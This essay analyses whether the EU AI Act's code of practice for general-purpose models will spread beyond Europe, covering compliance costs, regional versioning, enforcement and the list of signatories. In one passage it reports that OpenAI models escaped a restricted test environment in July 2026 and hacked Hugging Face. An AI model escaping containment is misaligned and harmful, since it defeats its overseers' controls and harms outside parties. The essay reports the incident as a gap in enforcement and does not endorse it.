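The central argument concerns non-divisibility, the difficulty of making separate versions of a product for different markets. A developer collects data, trains a model, which is expensive, then adjusts it, tests it and serves it to customers in many countries. Siegmann and Anderljung call it "early forking" when a rule forces the developer to split this process near the beginning. The company then has to pay for nearly everything twice. If the split comes late, it may only need a different setting for European users.

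Offering a different model in each region is most expensive when each one has to be trained separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $4.6 million to train, by one estimate, and the computing power used to train leading models had been doubling roughly every six months since about 2010. Once a company has paid for training, serving an additional customer costs comparatively little. A company that trains a second model for another region loses much of that advantage.

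Several of the code's requirements apply early in a model's development. If a publisher tells crawlers to stay away, a signatory can't collect its pages for the European model, and adding them for American users would require further training. Security is also hard to limit to one market, because a thief who copies a model's weights from a server in Virginia has the same model that runs in Frankfurt.

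Testing works differently because it produces knowledge. If a developer tests a model for Europe and discovers that it gives useful help with making a pathogen, the company also knows this about the same model already in use in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that American courts might treat a risk found in Europe as one the company should have known about at home. They admit that this could also have the opposite effect, since a company worried about lawsuits might separate its European and American products so that findings about one don't apply to the other.

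Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. Tesla restricted its Autopilot driver-assistance system there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer could add a filter for European users only, and reporting incidents to the AI Office doesn't oblige it to report them in Australia. The strongest version of the theory therefore predicts uneven spread, with training, testing and security practices spreading further than user-facing restrictions or reports to officials. Siegmann and Anderljung reached a similar view of the draft's rules for high-risk systems, and expected requirements on risk management, documentation, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most readily.

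This is also why the rules for models might spread further than the rest of the Act. In *EU's global ambitions for AI Act could depend on code of practice*, Bertuzzi (2024) suggested that the law could have a deeper effect at the model level, and noted that the international AI safety institutes also focus on models.

### A worked example

Siegmann and Anderljung express a company's choice as a comparison of profits. The following version is simpler and uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn €2 billion in Europe and €8 billion elsewhere, before it pays any of these costs:

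- F, the fixed cost of meeting the EU's rules, such as testing, documentation and security: €150 million
- L, the profit it loses outside Europe if it sells the compliant version there, perhaps because that version refuses more requests: €100 million
- D, the cost of building and maintaining a second version: €400 million

Leaving Europe would avoid all three costs but sacrifice the European profit, E, of €2 billion.

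| Choice | What it costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant version worldwide | F + L | €250 million |
| A compliant version for Europe and another elsewhere | F + D | €550 million |
| Leave Europe | E | €2,000 million |

One worldwide version is the cheapest choice when F + L is smaller than both F + D and E. Since F appears in both of the first two totals, it cancels out of that comparison, which leaves two conditions:

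L < D and F + L < E

A fall in D is the change most likely to reverse the result. Suppose the company can comply by adding a filter for European users, so that a separate version costs only €50 million. Two versions would then cost €200 million in total, less than the €250 million for one. The EU would get full compliance in Europe but have no influence elsewhere.

A rise in the fixed cost F would not have that effect, because the developer pays it whether it sells one version or two. The developer would do better by leaving the EU market only if F exceeded €1.9 billion. Expensive rules can therefore still spread, as long as most of the expense is fixed and the product remains attractive to customers elsewhere.

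Europe's share of the market also matters, because L probably grows with sales outside Europe. A drawback that puts off 1% of customers costs more when there are more customers. If L grew in proportion and D stayed at €400 million, non-European profit would have to more than quadruple, to above €32 billion, before two versions became cheaper than one. Europe would then provide less than 6% of total profit.

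All this assumes that the company obeys the law in Europe. If it ignored the rules everywhere, it would save €250 million. Its maximum fine would be 3% of its €15 billion worldwide turnover, or €450 million, so the fine alone would deter the company only if it thought the chance of paying the full amount was above 56%. But the Commission can also order a model off the market. Even without a fine, a one-in-eight chance of losing the whole €2 billion would cancel out the saving. The theory therefore depends on companies believing that the regulator will act.

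### From company practice to foreign law

Bradford's theory links the two effects through lobbying. A company that has already paid to meet EU rules has less to lose if its own government adopts them, and it gains if the new law imposes the same costs on domestic competitors that don't sell in Europe.

There is little evidence for this link. Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had demonstrated it for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing. They thought it more likely that a government would copy the Act because it considered the law well designed. According to Bradford, copying is also practical because EU laws are detailed and available in many languages, so a country with few specialists can in effect leave the drafting to Brussels.

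The EU can also promote its approach in international negotiations and standards bodies. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it implausible that the EU would spread its rules by rewarding countries for passing equivalent laws, because they expected the Act to contain few provisions for such rewards.

They expected imitation mainly from smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. They thought the US Congress was much less likely to follow, but considered California a plausible candidate. China had borrowed from EU law before, though it had already started writing its own AI rules.

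### What the view predicts

If the European market is too valuable to leave, nearly all large developers should keep offering their best models there, and most should sign the code. Bertuzzi expected signing to depend on whether companies such as Meta and Apple found the code more convenient than working out compliance alone. A refusal to sign would be modest evidence against the theory, because the company would still have to obey the Act. The evidence would be far stronger if major developers withdrew from Europe or routinely kept their newest models out of it. Signatures alone can't establish a Brussels effect, since a company can sign and still treat customers outside Europe differently.

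If the de facto effect occurs, developers will use the same safety framework, tests and security for a model wherever they sell it, and any versions made only for Europe will differ only by changes that are cheap to make late. Several companies had safety frameworks before the code existed, so a worldwide policy isn't enough to confirm the prediction. The most convincing evidence would be a practice that a company adopted because of the EU's rules, that no other law required, and that the company applied everywhere.

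If there is a de jure effect, other countries should pass laws that borrow from the Act or the code, starting with those that have close trade ties to Europe. Similar laws alone would be weak evidence, because legislators facing the same technology may reach the same answer independently. Laws that copy distinctive EU wording, or lawmakers who cite the EU as their model, would be better evidence. If Bradford is right about lobbying, some companies that already comply in Europe should also be asking their own governments for similar rules.

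## The case that Europe's reach will stay limited

A developer can train one model for the whole world and still follow many of the EU's rules only in Europe. Sceptics of the Brussels effect accept that large companies won't abandon the European market, but think these companies can comply there without changing much elsewhere.

### Duties that can stop at the border

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of this argument, which it credits to Christoph. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and other customers whatever their own law requires.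 This costs little because the company has already paid for the expensive part, the model itself.

How well this works depends on the duty.

| Duty | Can a company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Notification, technical documentation, EU representative | Yes, since these serve European authorities |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes, by giving it only to European customers |
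| Public summary of training content | Partly: anyone can read it, but the company owes it only for models it offers in the EU |
| Copyright policy | Partly: the complaints procedure can be European, but every user gets a model trained on the same data |
| Testing for systemic risks | Hardly: the results hold wherever the company sells the model |
| Safeguards | Filters yes, but not refusals trained into a shared model |
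| Incident reporting | Yes for the report, less so for the tracking behind it |
| Security of the weights | No, if all regions share the same weights |

The EU's copyright duty reaches further than sceptics sometimes suggest. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), it applies to any model that reaches the EU market, wherever the model was trained.

A company that treats regions differently also has to know where its customers are. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to be cheap, because checking IP addresses would probably satisfy the regulator. They also noted that some compliance costs grow with the number of users. Facebook, for example, employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report they cite. A developer whose staff review suspicious conversations likewise has a reason not to extend the practice beyond Europe, because reviewing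 more users' conversations costs more.

The main reply comes from Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite. Iradukunda argues that signatories would treat the code as a worldwide baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and adapting them market by market would cost too much. This is convincing for testing and security but less so for safeguards, because some can be applied outside the model. Christoph's argument also makes an exception for the most advanced models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the models themselves. The EU would have to specify those changes early enough to influence how developers build them.

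The EU's paperwork could also spread if other governments found it useful. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team deciding whether to write a report for Europe alone or one that regulators in Tokyo and Canberra could also use. If the AI Office required a standard summary of each evaluation, including the model version, the testers' access and their methods, a company could save money by using it everywhere. Without a common format, Christoph warns, the EU's investment could become "an expensive island". The idea is most promising for countries that import AI, since those hoping to build their own industry may prefer to develop their own tests. A shared way of reporting risks also wouldn't by itself make a model safer.

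### The decision with a cheaper split

The invented developer in the earlier example sold one compliant version worldwide, giving up €100 million in profit outside Europe, because a separate version would have cost €400 million. Either way it paid €150 million in fixed compliance costs. But it doesn't have to split everything or nothing. Suppose the same €100 million and €400 million break down like this:

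| Duties | Profit lost by applying them worldwide | Cost of limiting them to Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, testing and security | €20 million | €375 million |
| Safeguards on the deployed product | €60 million | €15 million |
| Documents and customer information | €20 million | €10 million |

The developer can choose the cheaper option in each row. It applies the training, testing and security rules everywhere and limits the rest to Europe. The total is 150 + 20 + 15 + 10 = €195 million, €55 million less than full compliance worldwide. Splitting costs only €25 million because the developer does not split the expensive part, which is training, testing and security.

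Customers outside Europe would get a model that the company had trained, tested and secured under EU rules, but without the safeguards it applied for European users. How much protection those Europe-only safeguards offer depends on the risk. If testing showed that the model could help someone make a pathogen, a filter only for European users would protect almost nobody, including Europeans.

The company might also face a backlash for such a double standard. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and they think AI companies are especially exposed because their own staff sometimes protest. In the example, if a scandal cost the company more than €45 million, applying the safeguards everywhere would be cheaper.

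### Engler's forecast

Alex Engler reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by looking at how companies build and sell different AI systems. The Brookings analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, covered the draft Act and appeared before ChatGPT and before the rules for general-purpose models were final.

Engler expected the clearest worldwide effect in products that governments already regulate, such as medical devices and industrial machinery, because their manufacturers want one production line and one set of tests. Even there, the EU would not set the rules alone, because foreign exporters, other governments and international standards bodies would influence the technical standards.

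Engler distinguished between global platforms and local software for AI used in services such as recruitment. LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on one worldwide network of users, so the company can't easily make a separate European version. A firm that builds CV-screening software already makes different models for different jobs and languages, and may follow the Act only for the European ones. It would lose some efficiency, but "code is far more flexible" than a conveyor belt. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, Engler's shorter version, concludes that companies can fairly easily run different workflows under different laws.

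Engler also expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, since adding a line of text is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because websites could just as easily show that line only to Europeans. Whether companies show it worldwide may therefore depend on what customers outside Europe expect.

A general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly into Engler's categories. Training one is like running a conveyor belt, in that it is hard to vary by country. But once the model is trained, the company can surround it with different code in each country, and European users lose nothing if Americans have different filters. Engler's reasoning therefore applies better to the deployed product than to the model, and the 2022 forecast is weak evidence about rules that lawmakers had not yet written.

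### Exporting the method without the rights

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expect parts of the Act to spread and worry that this could weaken the protection of fundamental rights.

The argument starts with the limits on the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have authorised it to, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis for a law on its own. Lawmakers so rested nearly all of the AI Act on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market. They also adopted the method of product safety law, under which a company checks its product against technical requirements before selling it.

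Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works reasonably well for a machine that might injure its operator, but badly for harms that nobody can quantify or practices that do little damage each time but add up. For example, a system that is slightly less helpful to people with foreign names might pass every individual check. Because the AI Act's requirements are abstract, companies and private standards bodies also end up deciding what protecting a right means in software.

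If the Act spreads through the market, companies elsewhere will build what its standards list and neglect anything the standards omit, while customers assume that a compliant system respects their rights. Governments with little technical expertise may copy the law along with its gaps, although most of them, unlike the EU, could legislate on rights directly. Almada and Radu think the Act is less likely to spread through governments than through companies.

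The last step concerns the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It was negotiating an AI treaty that might have filled some of the gaps. But in November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for the EU, and the draft instructions called for a treaty fully compatible with the Act. Almada and Radu see this as the EU using its influence to make the treaty more like its own law.

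This argument depends on the Act spreading, so it can't simply be added to the other arguments for limited reach. Almada and Radu count the rules for models with systemic risk among the Act's strictest and hardest to avoid, and they think large models are difficult to split by region. Overall, they think a "limited Brussels Effect" is likely, partly because complying with the Act would not be enough for a country with stronger rights law.

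Their objection is weakest for the code's four compulsory risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, because a method designed to prevent physical harm and disruption suits those risks. It is stronger for discrimination, which signatories don't always have to assess in full. Other legislatures can also add what the EU left out. Brazil's AI bill, for example, proposed individual rights that go beyond the Act's technical requirements.

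### Rich companies in two countries

US companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. The EU is therefore mostly regulating companies whose home governments have their own plans for AI. China has largely followed its own regulatory path, as Almada notes, and in February 2025 the US president issued a document on defending American companies from "overseas extortion".

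Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that few politicians used to pay attention when the EU regulated foreign technology, but that this has changed. The US federal government now treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic matter, which makes enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile. These developers can also afford a separate compliance operation for Europe. But there are only a few of them, which makes them easier to supervise.

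Few developers are likely to leave Europe altogether. Almada and Radu note that OpenAI's chief executive suggested in May 2023 that the company might withdraw its tools from the EU, then dropped the threat within a week. Delaying a launch in Europe costs much less than leaving. Suppose the invented developer earns its €10 billion evenly over 20 months, including €2 billion from Europe, and complying with EU rules takes a month longer than its other preparations. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost €500 million. Delaying it only in Europe would cost €100 million, and probably less, since many European customers would keep paying for the older model.

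The code requires a company to finish its risk assessment only by the European launch, so Americans could be using the model for a month before the assessment is done. Delaying that launch doesn't cancel the company's duties, however, and the late findings would still apply to American users. Paperwork alone also gives a signatory little reason to wait, since it can submit an interim report on the day of release.

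Models are harder to control once their weights are published. The European Commission treats offering a download in the EU as placing the model on the market. But once people have copied the file, neither the developer nor the Commission can recall every copy or monitor its use. Someone can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which usually takes far less than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that person takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third.

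A developer can also exclude the EU from its model's distribution. If another firm builds the model into a product, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly made this exclusion, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Copies would still reach Europe, and the Commission would probably have to pursue the smaller firms that brought them in.

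Yet open weights also make it harder to maintain separate versions. Everyone who downloads the file gets the same model, so a developer that wants to offer it legally in Europe must finish testing and safety training before releasing it, and users elsewhere get that version too. The EU therefore has the most influence over an open model before it is published, and the least over developers that earn nothing in Europe and don't plan to.

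### What limited reach would look like

If the sceptics are right, companies will release some models or features later in Europe than elsewhere, or offer Europeans versions with different filters and terms.

Compliance is also likely to be superficial, with companies producing the documents that the AI Office can demand and changing little else. As an early sign of this, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of the Act in AI companies' privacy documents. Only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly, whereas the GDPR's vocabulary was common. But the Act doesn't require companies to mention it in a privacy policy, and its duties for model providers had applied for only about three months when the study appeared.

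*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, points to contrary evidence from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's study of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cited the Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the law, but many of them sell in Europe and have to obey it there anyway.

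Sceptics also expect few countries to copy the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* attributes the lack of imitators to the law's complexity, its arrival ahead of international agreements, and the cost of audits and documents before a product goes on sale. That cost applies mainly to high-risk systems, so a country could copy the rules for models without it. But most countries have no leading developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues describe a government that must deal with models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". Such a government may find it more practical to regulate how people use AI. Almada adds that companies could lobby against EU-style laws if they find them burdensome or can comply by offering a separate product in Europe. CEPA thinks a serious AI accident could still change legislators' minds.

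The sceptics' view would be hard to defend if companies extended European filters, customer information or copyright complaints procedures to the rest of the world when no other law required it and a separate European version would have been cheap. Worldwide testing and security would not refute the sceptics, because those duties are hard to carry out for Europe alone.

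## The case that the EU can anchor a patchwork without ruling it

Proponents and critics of the Brussels effect both judge the EU by how far its rules spread beyond Europe. A third view is that the rules could matter even if they hardly spread, because a regulator with legal powers can check company promises that nobody else can. That would remain true even if other parliaments ignored the AI Act and companies kept much of their compliance inside Europe.

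### Learning instead of copying

Part of the theory comes from *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* by Ben Crum of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. The paper contrasts Bradford's account with "experimentalist governance", an idea Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin set out in 2008. Under this model, independent jurisdictions face the same problem, but nobody knows which instruments work and no central body sets the rules. Each jurisdiction tries its own approach, watches how the others fare, and borrows whatever seems to suit its circumstances. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where conditions differ.

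Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum. At one extreme, everyone recognises the EU as the world's rule-setter. Further along, the EU is one of several experimenters, and foreign ideas change EU law about as much as EU law changes other countries' laws.

Crum expects AI to fall nearer the experimentalist end, partly because its harms are uncertain. Lawmakers who wrote data protection rules could build on established privacy law, but those writing AI rules have fewer precedents. The Act also mostly sets out procedures and leaves the details of the model rules to the code, which makes it hard to copy but fairly easy to revise. For instance, Crum notes that the Act does not address existential threats, a gap the code partly fills by requiring providers to assess the risk of loss of control. Like Engler, Crum claims that AI products are easy to vary by country, but this fits applications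 better than models.

*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, makes the more practical case that the code can be a "playbook" for other regulators, including those that don't want strict laws. It asks the AI Office to publish a frank account of the drafting, with lessons on questions such as which meetings to close and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies. It also asks the office to share its findings with the network of AI safety institutes and the OECD. Governments could use these lessons even if no developer changed its practices.

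But any country's experiment can teach others something. To be an anchor, the EU has to supply something that voluntary arrangements lack. Prović suggests this might be legal force, describing the code as a way to "formalise and add legal weight to emerging international norms" more than a way to export new ones.

### The argument in four premises

The full argument runs as follows:

1. Companies have already promised much of what the code asks.
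2. The code turns those promises into documents that a regulator can demand.
3. A false or broken promise then has a legal price in one large market.
4. What officials learn there, or make a company fix there, benefits users elsewhere.

If all four premises hold, the EU strengthens the voluntary arrangements even if nobody copies its law. The second premise is the most secure, and the fourth is the least secure.

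### One promise, from company policy to code

Risk thresholds are a good test of the first premise. A threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough that its developer must add safeguards or stop.

Companies had safety policies for advanced AI before the EU had its code of practice. OpenAI adopted its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023. By August 2024 METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models, had listed the elements that OpenAI's policy shared with those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it later looked for the same elements in nine more companies' policies. The first element listed in METR (2025) is capability thresholds, at which a particular ability "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". The policies set these thresholds in different ways. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, according to METR's *Common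 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge of May 2024 promised to say at what threshold a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and how they would stay below it, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They also promised to take advice on these thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

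The code keeps this structure and tightens it. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a signatory defines risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company then adds a safety margin, in case its tests missed an ability or someone finds a way around its safeguards. The code also adapts the Seoul line about home governments by requiring a signatory to disclose whether governments influence its decision to proceed. It does not adopt the shared thresholds that governments discussed in Seoul, so each company still sets its own limit.

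Companies had promised thresholds before the code existed, but they had promised little about what a threshold should contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe", with no measurable condition attached. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, an outsider could not have used most of these thresholds to predict a company's decision.

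Other parts of the code have even less precedent. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. The code doesn't strictly require one, but the surest way for a large company to satisfy its rules on responsibility includes assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or products. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, whereas the code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Prović names copyright as the clear exception to the international consensus the code builds on.

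The first premise is therefore much more true of the code's headings than of its contents. CSIS found something similar when it compared American state laws, the code and the Seoul pledge, which share procedures such as risk assessment but differ in what they govern. The code's additions make it more useful than a transcription of old promises, but they also mean that EU officials can't always tell a company that they are only holding it to what it promised.

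### What officials can demand, and what they can check

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, so they could skip those steps without breaking their commitments. The code, by contrast, requires signatories to supply material that officials can test. For each relevant evaluation, the model report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, it must therefore show some of the failures, which might reveal that the model was never given the right tools.

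The report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least twice a year. It also keeps a record of its key decisions on risk and retains technical documentation for ten years. The AI Office has used its power to demand information, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal demands to 24 August 2026.

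Companies still define many of the terms in these documents. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, so the tests could not show whether it was able to do them. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, which risked overstating the danger. A rival could count them as failures and report a lower risk for a very similar model. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such judgements arise, so that every company has to explain its choices in the same place. Officials could then compare the explanations without imposing one method.

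A bigger difficulty is checking whether the answers are true. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had wanted 100. The second premise is secure because it claims only that a regulator can demand the documents, but the argument as a whole also depends on having people who can judge their quality.

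### The price of a broken promise

The third premise combines two offences. Lying to officials is the simpler one, because a false answer to a formal request can by itself lead to a fine.

Breaking a promise is harder to punish. Suppose a company commits in its framework to adding a safeguard before releasing any model that reaches its third risk tier, then releases one without it. To fine the company, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act itself, most likely a failure to mitigate a systemic risk. The broken promise would be useful evidence, and officials might find a record of it in the company's files, since signatories must document their own lapses.

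Some American states target the promise more directly. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless they are made in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the maximum penalty there at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's advantage is its larger penalties. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation.

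EU law also covers less than the companies promised. The Seoul pledge applies to developing models as well as deploying them, while the Act generally exempts testing before release. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New York Times, in the article that Uuk cites, called this a murky area for enforcement. A company that breaks a promise about what happens inside its laboratory may therefore face no clear legal penalty in Europe, even when outsiders are harmed as a result.

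### What reaches people outside Europe

The fourth premise depends partly on the same technical details as the Brussels effect. Users in Brazil get the change if a company retrains its model, but not if it only adds a filter for Europeans.

It also depends on information crossing borders, which secrecy could limit. The public sees only summaries, so a regulator in Brasília might learn little more from the code than a newspaper reader would.

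The code provides one way around this. Independent evaluators who test a model after its release normally also get a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they generally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Signatories can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse. A Brazilian official could then read the results of a test that took place because of a European rule. This works only if evaluators choose to publish, and companies needn't provide this access for models that count as "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

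AI Office officials could also share what they know with their counterparts abroad. The safety chapter's chairs urged the office to use its "unique insights" to engage much more actively in international forums, while respecting trade secrets. The office was already one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in the international network's third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It also has an agreement with Singapore's AI Safety Institute to exchange information, test models together and develop tools, as EU Reporter described. These arrangements help officials learn how to test, but they don't show that the AI Office passes on the confidential reports it receives from companies.

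Legal powers may even discourage developers from sharing their models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead*, a brief on cooperation between the AI Office and Britain's institute, points out that the British body handles companies' proprietary information while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that lends the British institute an unreleased model might stop if the results could support an EU fine. But voluntary access is already fragile. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release, as Martino Lena mentions, and the institute could not compel access.

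Foreign institutes can also work with each other without the EU. In May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed to share information on AI risks and do joint research (Australian Government, 2026). The EU has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body might eventually help publish findings that the AI Office can't easily publish alone.

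For now, knowledge about testing methods is easier to share across borders than knowledge about particular models. Prović hopes the code's reports and incident logs will also form the first empirical record of how leading AI companies manage risk, and show which of their risk assessments proved right. The AI Office could publish some of those conclusions in aggregate without revealing any company's secrets, and other governments could use them without having to trust the office's judgment of a particular model.

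### How anchoring differs from spreading

EU rules spread when companies or governments elsewhere adopt them. They act as an anchor when others keep their own arrangements but use something the EU rules have produced.

The weakest evidence of the code's influence is that other bodies cite it. METR (2025) has published an example safety framework that draws primarily on the code's safety chapter and is in the public domain for any developer to use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's measures with the practices of eight developers, including Meta, which rejected the code, and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. Outsiders can therefore judge a company against the code whether or not it has signed. But a well-written voluntary standard could serve the same purpose, so citations alone don't show that the EU's legal powers matter.

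Shared evaluations would be better evidence if they depended on those powers. The joint exercise with other institutes does not count, because it took place before the Act's duties for models began. A shared evaluation would count if an institute in Tokyo used test results that a company had prepared for the AI Office, or if a finding from Tokyo led the office to demand documents that only the office could get.

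The most telling evidence would be a government that accepted EU compliance in place of its own checks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, proposed this. It would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publication condition by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, so Illinois would have relied on the EU's rules without copying them. The law that Illinois did enact has a similar mechanism, but it recognises equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

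### The risks of relying on Brussels

Cunningham's bill also shows how a weak anchor could do harm. If it had passed and the AI Office had then failed to enforce its rules, developers would have been protected from lawsuits in return for a promise that nobody checked. People in Illinois would have been worse off than under the same bill without its reference to Europe.

Most of the patchwork is less exposed than that, because the companies' policies and the Seoul pledge predate the code and would survive its failure. The danger is greatest where a government drops its own checks because it trusts the EU's, so other regulators would do better to treat an EU report as evidence and keep the right to disagree with it.

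The code could also entrench the industry's current habits. It defines "best practice" as whatever developers of the most advanced models accept as best, which lets the companies set much of their own standard. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%. They also found that several companies judge their risks relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry.

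The code has some protection against this. It often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and its regular reviews give officials a chance to tighten it. A score of 54% would also be triple the current median, so even matching the industry's own best practices would be a large improvement. Officials can also look outside the industry, as the European Commission's October 2026 report on responsibility for risk does by drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. That helps most with management, where boards and auditors have long experience, and less with analysing the risks of advanced AI, for which companies are still inventing the methods.

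The last objection is that a patchwork with one serious enforcer isn't very plural. Crum's experimentalism assumes there is no central rule-setter. If other governments leave the checking to the AI Office, they will learn only what its staff think to ask about, and any political pressure on the office will affect them all. The American state laws partly answer this objection, despite their smaller fines, because they let other officials ask different questions. From 2028, for example, Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year, while the code calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate". If those audits uncover problems that the companies' reports to the AI Office missed, the EU will have a reason to copy Illinois's requirement.

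## Who signed, who refused, and the case for refusing

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed any part of the code, and neither had any Chinese developer.

### Why the list got shorter

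Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for providers began. An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's page lists 28, but by 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, there were 21. Eight companies were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined.

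The Commission gave no reason on the page. The most likely explanation is that the eight had no general-purpose model for the code to cover. The Commission accepts signatures from "potential future" providers as well as existing ones, so a small firm could sign in 2025 based on its plans. Such a firm had less reason to stay on the list as the date approached when officials could demand documents and impose fines. The companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them, but no major developer left the list.

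### Sorting the signatories

The total number of signatories is a poor guide to how many of the most capable models the code covers. A company that makes no model with systemic risk may sign the safety chapter if it specifies which of its models it will apply the chapter to. The list doesn't show which signatories make models with systemic risk, so the grouping below is an estimate based on the models each company is known for.

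| Likely position | Full signatories |
|---|---|
| Develops some of the most capable models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Probably has a model above the threshold | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI |
| Mostly smaller or specialised models | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

The last group includes Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company. Cohere and IBM, which build language models for businesses, are harder to place. On this estimate, only six of the 21 need the safety chapter, or seven companies with xAI. That is within the five to fifteen that the code's drafters expected. The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed.

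Meta is therefore the only one of the best-known American developers of general-purpose models that has signed no part of the code. The others have all signed at least part of it, which is roughly what the theory of the Brussels effect predicted for companies that earn a lot in Europe. The prediction fails for Chinese developers. Apple and Nvidia also develop general-purpose models and have not signed, but they have attracted much less attention than Meta.

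### Signing with reservations

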